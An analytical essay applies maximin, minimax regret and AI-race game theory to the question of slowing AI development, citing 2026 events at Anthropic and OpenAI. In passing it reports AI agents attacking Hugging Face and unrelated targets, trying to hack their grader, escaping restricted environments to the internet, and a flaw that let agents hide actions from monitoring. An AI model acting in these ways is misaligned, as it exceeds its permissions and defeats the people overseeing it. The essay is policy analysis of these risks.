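Sunstein's objections concern maximin in regulation generally, and he does not respond to Tokson by name. His warning that removing one worst case may create new risks applies even under maximin, because it adds a bad outcome to those the precaution could cause. So no one can treat slowing AI as safe until they have looked for its own worst case, though the warning doesn't prove that slowing is a mistake.

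Maximin can also go wrong when removing hazards is expensive. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities, along with as many lesser but still extremely bad ones, some of them 90% likely. It can remove any hazard at a high price. Maximin would have it spend everything on the first group, perhaps leaving nothing for the hazards that are 90% likely.

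His other objection, in *Maximin* (2020), concerns benefits. Sunstein calls extraordinarily high payoffs that a technology may offer with a low or unknown probability "miracles", and suggests they may be the mirror image of worst cases. Maximin ignores best outcomes, so a possible miracle can only be a reason to reject the rule, by showing that Rawls's second condition fails.

In Sunstein's example, one option yields 10 at best and −5 at worst, and a second yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein would first ask how much the difference between −5 and −6 matters. If it is trivial and 15 is much better than 10, the first option is hardly mandatory. If it is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes much more attractive. He also allows for maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome, when the downsides are roughly equal and one upside is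 far larger.

For AI, how much a missed miracle matters depends on how bad delay could be. If delay reliably prevents extinction, the worst outcome of speeding is far worse than that of delay, and missing a miracle is a weak reason to run the risk. If delay can also end in extinction, the worst outcomes are similar, and Sunstein's reasoning favours the option with the larger upside.

Enormous benefits, like catastrophic threats, have to be credible to count. Phillips-Robins (2022) remarks in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that a claim that a policy can save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it can save billions suggests an error in the evaluation. This applies equally to promises that AI will end disease and promises that a treaty will save humanity.

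Sunstein ends by endorsing strong protective measures when the threat of catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He mentions AI among the examples. His objections show that a frightening worst case does not by itself justify every precaution, but a slowdown could still be justified if its drawbacks and new risks are modest compared with the danger it removes.

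### Manson's parity objection

If any conceivable side effect counts as a possible outcome, every precaution could lead to catastrophe. The philosopher Neil Manson raised this problem in 2002 for what he called the catastrophe principle, which demands precautions whenever a catastrophe is possible for all anyone knows. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain his objection by comparing it with a reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal can be read as recommending Christian belief as a precaution against eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God rewards those who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of caution, so belief could also lead to eternal suffering.

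Suppose someone defends a pause in AI development only on the ground that, for all we know, superintelligence might kill everyone. An opponent can answer that, for all we know, a hostile alien fleet might be on its way, and only superintelligence could defeat it. Extinction is then the worst possible outcome of both policies, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either one.

The precautionary principle could require some minimum of evidence before a threat counts, though Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can set that minimum at the right level. If it is very low, every activity is a threat, and if it is high, the principle no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, where its supporters wanted to use it. Phillips-Robins argues that regulators can set a sensible threshold only by using probabilities, and might as well use those probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein sees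 a similar puzzle in Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires a judgment about its probability.

Steel adds that even a fixed threshold would not solve the problem, since the harm from the precaution may also pass it. He therefore also requires the precautionary principle to be applied consistently. In his account, each version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be and what precaution follows. A version that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Steel's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If every version that would justify a preemptive war would also recommend against it because of the harm the war might do, the principle cannot justify the war.

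To choose a version of the principle, Steel first specifies the harm to be avoided, then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent recommendations. Suppose we grade evidence from 1, for a bare possibility, to 5, for near-proof. Suppose also that AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is graded 3, and a pandemic that AI would have prevented is graded 2. At a standard of 1 or 2, both threats count, and the principle recommends both slowing down and not slowing down. At 3, only AI takeover counts, so the principle consistently recommends slowing down. If both threats were graded 3, no standard would work, because any standard up to 3 would count both threats and a higher one would count neither.

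This answers Manson, because there will never be better evidence for the alien fleet than for AI takeover. But even a small difference in evidence then decides the choice, and the less well supported threat is ignored completely. That is hard to accept when the two threats are almost equally credible. The result can also depend on the precaution proposed, which is an advantage. The threat of a catastrophe caused by a rival may rule out a unilateral slowdown but not a coordinated one.

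A precautionary rule can be consistent and still not be rational. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious version of such a rule conflicts with reasonable conditions on choice. Critics replied that he assumed decision-makers know more about outcomes and likelihoods than they do when they need precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to deep uncertainty, so defenders of precaution cannot avoid them just by pointing out that the probabilities are unknown.

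### One standard for three threats

One possible standard for deciding which threats to count is plausibility. The philosopher David Resnik proposes that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based on criteria such as coherence, analogy, precedent and explanatory power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he does not equate plausibility with probability, and that a plausible threat may be one we think is nearly impossible.

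A fair way to apply these criteria is to break each threat into steps and require the same support for each. The last step should always be that the policy makes a difference, since a catastrophe that would happen anyway is no reason to choose one pace over another.

| Threat | Step with the best support | Step with the weakest support |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems sometimes pursue aims that their developers did not intend | A system becomes able to overpower humanity, and a slower pace would have prevented this |
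| A rival's catastrophe | Several companies and countries are developing advanced AI | The rival's system causes a catastrophe that the leader's system would not have caused |
| A preventable pandemic | Pandemics have killed millions of people | A pandemic kills everyone, and AI that the slowdown postponed would have stopped it |

A rival can cause an AI catastrophe only if AI is capable of causing one. Someone who counts this threat as credible has therefore accepted most of the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe at the present pace. To count only the threat from rivals, they would need to show that the leading developers are careful enough to remove a danger that their rivals would not, and a rival's recklessness is little evidence of that.

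How credible a pandemic is as a threat depends on how we define the harm. Phillips-Robins counts threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people as catastrophic, and in 2022 he put the death toll of Covid-19 at 22 million. He also notes that the deadliest pandemics account for most pandemic deaths. A pandemic has better precedents than AI takeover if we count any disaster that kills tens of millions. If we count only extinction, neither has a direct precedent, and the argument for each relies on analogy.

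All three threats share a weakness in the last step. Supporters of a slowdown have to explain how extra time would make AI safer, and opponents have to explain how earlier AI would have stopped the pandemic without making an attack easier. No past event can confirm either claim directly. If we demand a precedent for the complete chain, none of the three threats is credible enough to count. All three probably are if we require only a known mechanism and a reasonable analogy for each step, a standard that still excludes the alien fleet.

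The realism test rules out fanciful threats but doesn't give either side a list of the threats that should count. The difficulty comes partly from treating each threat as either credible or not, which maxmin expected utility avoids. That rule does require probabilities, but a rough upper limit for each threat is enough.

### When a missed benefit counts

Maximin compares how good outcomes are, not how much better they could have been. If a slowdown leaves people healthy, free and moderately prosperous, the outcome is still good even if AI would have made them ten times richer. Forgone growth affects the recommendation only if life without it is terrible, as it might be for people who would otherwise starve or die of a curable disease.

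Another rule, minimax regret, treats every missed benefit as a loss. For each state, we subtract what each option delivers from the best outcome that any available option offers. The difference is the option's regret in that state. We then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the invented example below, 0 again stands for extinction, and safe AI has an exceptionally good outcome of 150.

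| State | Outcome of continuing | Outcome of slowing | Shortfall of continuing | Shortfall of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe at the present pace | 150 | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| The present pace ends in extinction, and slower work prevents it | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Under maximin, slowing is the better choice because its worst outcome is 60, compared with 0 for continuing. Under minimax regret, continuing is better because it falls short of the alternative by at most 60 points, while slowing can fall short by 80. People who miss out on 80 points in the first row still end up with 70, while those who lose 60 in the second row die.

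If safe AI were worth 100 instead of 150, the largest shortfall from slowing would fall to 30 and both rules would recommend slowing. The break-even value is 130. Unlike maximin, minimax regret therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

The rule is also sensitive to options that nobody adopts. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 if AI is safe, and someone then proposes accelerating, which is worth 150 if AI is safe and 0 if it isn't. The best attainable outcome if AI is safe is now 150, so the largest shortfall of slowing rises from 30 to 80, while the largest shortfall of continuing stays at 60. Continuing now ranks above slowing, although the outcomes of both are unchanged. An advocate of speed could therefore reverse the ranking just by describing a very good future, unless the best attainable outcome has to pass the same test of realism as the worst.

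Measuring shortfalls doesn't always support going faster. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, iron acetate might save a dying lake. Losing the lake scores −12, and the chemical's harm to land animals scores −5. Maximin recommends doing nothing, because a failed treatment would score −17. Minimax regret recommends treatment, because its largest shortfall is 5, if the chemical fails, while the largest shortfall of doing nothing is 7, if the chemical would have worked. A slowdown may likewise do harm without making AI safer. That possibility could make it the worse choice under maximin, but minimax regret could still favour it because it might work.

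Hansson prefers to interpret precaution as maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to missed benefits. They disagree about what we should compare, so better evidence about AI would not settle the disagreement.

### Andreessen and the difference between killing and letting die

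The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes the missed benefits of AI as if someone had attacked the people who go without them. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

The claim that delay kills people combines a claim about outcomes, that some people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived, with a claim about responsibility for their deaths. If the claim about outcomes is true, these people lose more than an extra benefit, because death is a terrible outcome. Their deaths can count under maximin without switching to a measure of shortfalls, provided that the rule is applied to what happens to individuals and not only to the fate of humanity.

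The second claim is that whoever slows AI down kills these people. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to rescue her. A company that postpones an AI system is like one that abandons research on a drug. Patients may die for lack of the drug, but the company has not killed them. If a company launches an AI system that kills people, however, it has caused their deaths. The distinction therefore favours caution when a company is deciding about its own work.

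The case of governments is less clear. The philosopher Stephen John argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a government's duty not to harm its people overrides its weaker duty to do them good. Benefits lost to regulation would then matter less than harm. Steel objects that enacting a regulation is itself an action, so the harm it causes falls under the duty not to harm, while the argument for enacting it relies on the duty to protect. By the same reasoning, a government that bans AI stops other people from providing a cure, which is more like blocking an ambulance than declining to drive one.

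Andreessen's accusation is therefore more serious against a ban than against a company that chooses to wait. But "murder" is the wrong word for a ban meant to protect the public. If the ambulance has faulty brakes and the street is crowded, an official who stops it is trying to keep it from killing bystanders. Whether the official is right depends on how dangerous the brakes are and how badly the patient needs help.

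The distinction is also no reason to leave the patient out of the decision. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. Antibiotics before surgery would then count as a precaution against infection, whatever their effect on resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nothing justifies disregarding plausible and significant harm from a proposed action. A government may consider itself less responsible for deaths it allows than for deaths it causes, but it should still include deaths during an AI slowdown in its list of possible outcomes.

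## The less cautious rival as the worst case of slowing down alone

If a developer slows down and falls behind, and a careless rival then causes a catastrophe, the developer hasn't caused it. But people would still die, so the catastrophe belongs on the list of possible outcomes of slowing down alone. Fear of this outcome led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop promising that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company warns that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe.

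The argument has four premises:

1. If this developer slows down, someone else will build the technology anyway.
2. That party is less careful, or would use the technology worse.
3. It will not slow down in response.
4. The lead that the developer gives up would have bought safety.

If any of the four premises is false, the argument fails. For example, a rival that is just as careful and well-meaning as the developer it overtook would be no more dangerous. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. This matters under any decision rule that uses probabilities, but not under maximin.

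### What companies and governments have written about rivals

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 makes any delay depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
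| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year. None of the three commitments requires a delay when rivals are close behind and nobody knows how careful they are. That may well be the usual situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

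Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional pledge to a conditional one "massive". Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

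Under the revised safety rules OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) lists the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

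OpenAI could lower its standards considerably and still meet these conditions, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the overall risk. Unlike Anthropic's clause, which limits a promise to delay, OpenAI's permits it to relax its safeguards.

Governments apply the argument to countries. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei also opposes a full stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

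### How soon someone else would build it

Many organisations are trying to build advanced AI. GovAI counts 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar safety frameworks. The strongest evidence for the first premise is how close together the leaders are. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the average Chinese lag is about seven months. The article suggests adding two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

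How long a lead lasts depends on how fast both sides move. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, so the follower would need *L* months at the normal pace to reach the leader's present position. If the leader slows to a fraction *s* of the normal pace and the follower moves at a fraction *r*, the follower catches up after *L*/(*r* − *s*) months. If *r* is no greater than *s*, the follower never catches up. In the table, a lead of three months represents a typical gap between American companies, and a lead of seven months represents the gap between the United States and China.

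| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | A 3-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half | Full | 6 months | 14 months |
| Stopped | Half | 6 months | 14 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 12 months | 28 months |

The third row matters because a follower's pace may depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding in another rider's slipstream. The developers can train their own models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation, wait for training materials to become cheaper, or adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work.

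According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation lets Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

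These estimates rest on little evidence, and other ways of closing the gap could improve. In July 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that unauthorised distillation was rapidly closing the gap. Anthropic has since said that new safeguards appear to have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Programming is the skill an AI system most needs to help build its successor, but hiding a model's reasoning gives less protection there, because customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes.

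The political objection to the first premise is that competitors respond to law and money. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which technologies companies find profitable. The leader also affects how hard its competitors try. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead induces others to race.

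If one company stops, someone else will probably build comparable systems eventually. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that they will do so before the extra time has made AI much safer. This is more plausible when one American company slows alone than when the whole country does. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the United States could slow its own companies by law and keep some of its lead without a treaty. That national lead would do little for a single company whose American rivals are three months behind.

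### Whether the rival is less careful

Some developers seem more reckless than others. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. In America, the clearest warning came in July 2026, when a group of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Someone at a more careful company might reasonably not want OpenAI to reach that point first.

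But Amodei also writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. If he is right, the attack supports the claim that AI is dangerous in general more than the claim that one company can safely lead.

Outsiders also have trouble telling who is careful. A published framework records what a company intends to do, so GovAI's count reveals little about what companies actually do. When the evaluators METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal system, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security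 overhaul* (2026). Without similar access to every developer, nobody can rank them with much confidence.

The companies lack this knowledge too. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in this position can fear that its rivals are less careful, but it doesn't know that they are. If two companies both press ahead because each thinks the other is more reckless, at least one of them is wrong. The race then makes the less careful company more likely to win.

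### Whether the rival would slow down too

Most public reactions to Amodei's September essay support the premise that rivals would carry on. Besides Trump's refusal, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Elon Musk endorsed the call and thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, but he doubted that research itself would slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

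But companies do sometimes copy each other's safety measures, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

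But giving evaluators access gives up far less of a lead than stopping work does. Amodei's plan reflects this, since Anthropic commits to evaluator access on its own. Limits on the pace of progress come only in the next step, when companies in democratic countries act together with their governments' help. The last step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake, and that he wants tighter controls on advanced chips. The plan shares its slogan with *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter in which AI company employees called for an international framework.

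The premise that rivals will not slow down is a weaker objection to national regulation than to voluntary restraint by one company, because regulation would also bind that company's nearest rivals. In November, Amodei proposed that Congress forbid companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Every American company would have to wait, so none would lose ground to the others.

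### What the lead would have bought

A lead improves safety only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. Suppose a company is seven months ahead when it builds a system that it cannot yet control. It can spend up to seven months making the system safer before anyone catches up. If it had given up its lead earlier, when its models were too weak to be dangerous, it would face the same problem with a rival just as far along. The argument about a less cautious rival therefore bears on when a developer should slow down, but it can't show that a developer should never do so.

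Amodei thinks the right moment for a pause has come. He believes one made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to solve the problems of later AI was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models have enough of these dangerous abilities to be worth studying, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

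By Amodei's figures, a company could delay by a few months if it gave up its entire lead over other American companies, and by six to twelve months if it gave up its entire lead over China. A delay of a year or two would usually require its rivals to slow down as well.

The case for keeping a lead is stronger if AI speeds up AI research. According to WPXI, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributes much of the gain to help from AI. A leader with better AI could then pull further ahead by continuing, and each month of delay would shorten its lead by more than a month. But faster progress also leaves less time to notice that something has gone wrong, which strengthens the case for slowing.

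Critics doubt that a company will use its lead for safety when the time comes. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of models remain before AI becomes decisively dangerous, in which case the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in all. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, which is within the range Amodei says would help. Häggström wants development to stop altogether.

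### The delays of 2026 as a partial test

In 2026, both companies held back work that might have strengthened their position.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | Four months, from February to June |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | The initial training, or pretraining, of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

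*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's defence of holding back Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is critical of Anthropic, Amodei said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September because one of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found weaknesses including previously unknown software flaws, which let agents escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before resuming training.

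The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's autumn delay let the company move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. No incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

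These cases support the claim that extra time can make AI safer, at least for computer security. They provide less evidence about whether the models share human goals, which nobody can check by counting repaired flaws. An 11-day pause may also improve safety without requiring much of a lead, because no rival is likely to gain a decisive advantage in 11 days.

The evidence on how rivals responded is mixed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began, probably too soon to be a reaction. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that republishes commentary. Google claims the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google evidently kept releasing models, but these came out before Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November,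 so they aren't evidence of how it reacted to the announcement.

OpenAI published its own statement a few hours after Amodei's. It proposed shared standards and limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, but did not offer a matching delay. It also said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure. These events don't show that any rival took a lasting lead because of a pause, or that any slowed down because a competitor had.

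It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic did tell investors in October that it had delayed the work for more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei says will make up some but not all of the lost time. Anthropic also released two more models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a major stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

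Even the four-month delay for Mythos was shorter than most estimates of the lead over China, and it affected release rather than all research. The test therefore provides little evidence about a pause long enough for a rival to build superintelligence first.

### A rival's accident and a rival's dominance

People who warn about rivals may fear an accident, in which the rival loses control of its AI and the AI kills everyone, or dominance, in which the rival keeps control and uses AI to rule everyone else. Anthropic's remark about weak protections fits an accident better, while Trump's slogan and Amodei's warning about authoritarian states fit dominance. A very careful dictatorship could be unlikely to cause an accident and still be the worst rival to end up dominant.

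Maximin treats the two differently. In the invented example below, 0 again stands for extinction, and life under a dominant rival is worth 20.

| State | Continue | Slow down alone |
|---|---|---|
| The present pace ends in extinction, and slower work prevents it | 0 | 60 |
| A rival overtakes whoever slows alone and has an accident | 80 | 0 |
| A rival overtakes whoever slows alone and dominates | 80 | 20 |

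As before, continuing is the better choice if the list includes only the rival states, and the two options tie at 0 if it includes both the first state and a rival's accident. If the list includes the first state, and the rival could dominate but not cause an accident, the worst outcome of slowing alone is 20, so slowing alone is the maximin choice even if dominance is nearly certain.

Anyone who uses maximin to argue for continuing must therefore show that continuing can't lead to extinction. That claim is hard to reconcile with a warning that a rival could cause extinction by accident. An argument based on fear of the rival's dominance avoids this contradiction, but maximin then supports continuing only if the leader's own AI can't cause extinction or if dominance is worse than extinction.

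Some people may consider a permanent tyranny an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would lose its prospects for good. If life under it were terrible enough to score −10, maximin would again favour continuing. Showing that the rival is authoritarian is not enough to justify that score, which depends on how bad life under its rule would be. A regime that eventually fell would be less terrible than one that AI made permanent.

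Under maxmin expected utility, it matters less whether the rival causes an accident or gains dominance. Suppose survival is again worth 100 after continuing and 70 after slowing. If slowing carries no risk, the break-even chance of extinction from continuing is 30%. It rises to 47.5% if slowing carries up to a 25% chance of a rival's accident, and to 42.5% if it carries the same chance of a rival's dominance instead. Dominance counts heavily here because it is likely, even though it is not the worst outcome.

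The two dangers also call for different precautions. Amodei hopes that competitors will adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. That could make a rival's accident less likely, but a government that can control its AI more reliably may find it easier to dominate others. Limits on chip exports could help against both dangers by keeping the rival further behind, but they would not make its AI safer once it caught up.

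## What models of AI races say about stopping first

The tables so far treat a rival's conduct as a fixed state of the world. But a rival chooses its conduct, and that choice may depend on what the developer does. Game theory studies such choices, where each side responds to what it expects the other to do.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to stop or race. The invented figures below show how good each outcome is for one developer, on the usual scale where 0 is extinction. The other developer faces the same figures.

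| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 70 | 10 |
| Race | 50 | 20 |

A developer that stops could get as little as 10, while one that races gets at least 20, so a developer that guards against the worst its rival could do will race. The rival reasons the same way, so both race, which is what each was guarding against. Each gets 20, although both would prefer the 70 they would get if both stopped.

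It is a Nash equilibrium for both developers to race, because neither could do better by changing only its own choice. A joint stop is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to stop gets 70 by stopping and only 50 by racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Stopping has the higher expected utility if the rival is more than one-third likely to stop. If racing while the rival stops were worth 90 instead of 50, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, so trust alone would not produce a joint stop.

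Remarks by two chief executives in Davos in January 2026 bear on which game AI companies are playing. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered, "I think so." In a joint session with Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he expected AI to match humans at everything in one or two years, but wished it would take five to ten. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he blamed the difficulty of slowing down on "geopolitical adversaries", with whom an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If America stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

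Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, disputes that label. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep racing even if everyone else stopped. Hassabis's answer, if he meant it, fits a stag hunt better.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

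A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

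*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take more risks when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less than cutting corners.

The table gives the probability of disaster for *μ* = 1.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
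|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to stay in the race. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more care the larger its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. This supports one premise of the argument about rivals, that a lead is worth keeping.

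Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a race with many teams is unlikely to be weak.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, focused on industry structure, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts towards speed, and the AI it builds is more likely to cause doom. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of succeeding is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology closer, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, binding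 commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, but may also wait so they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. A rival that waits for this reason would not take the lead from a developer that slowed down.

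In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once. No team can stop, see that another has stopped, or respond, so the model cannot show whether a rival would also stop if one team stopped first.

### How far firms go when they can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that respond to each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end all profits for both. Its hazard, the rate at which it arrives, depends only on how advanced the leading firm is and never falls as technology advances. It is as if the disaster would strike at some level of technology that nobody knows in advance. Once both firms have stopped, the danger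 ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

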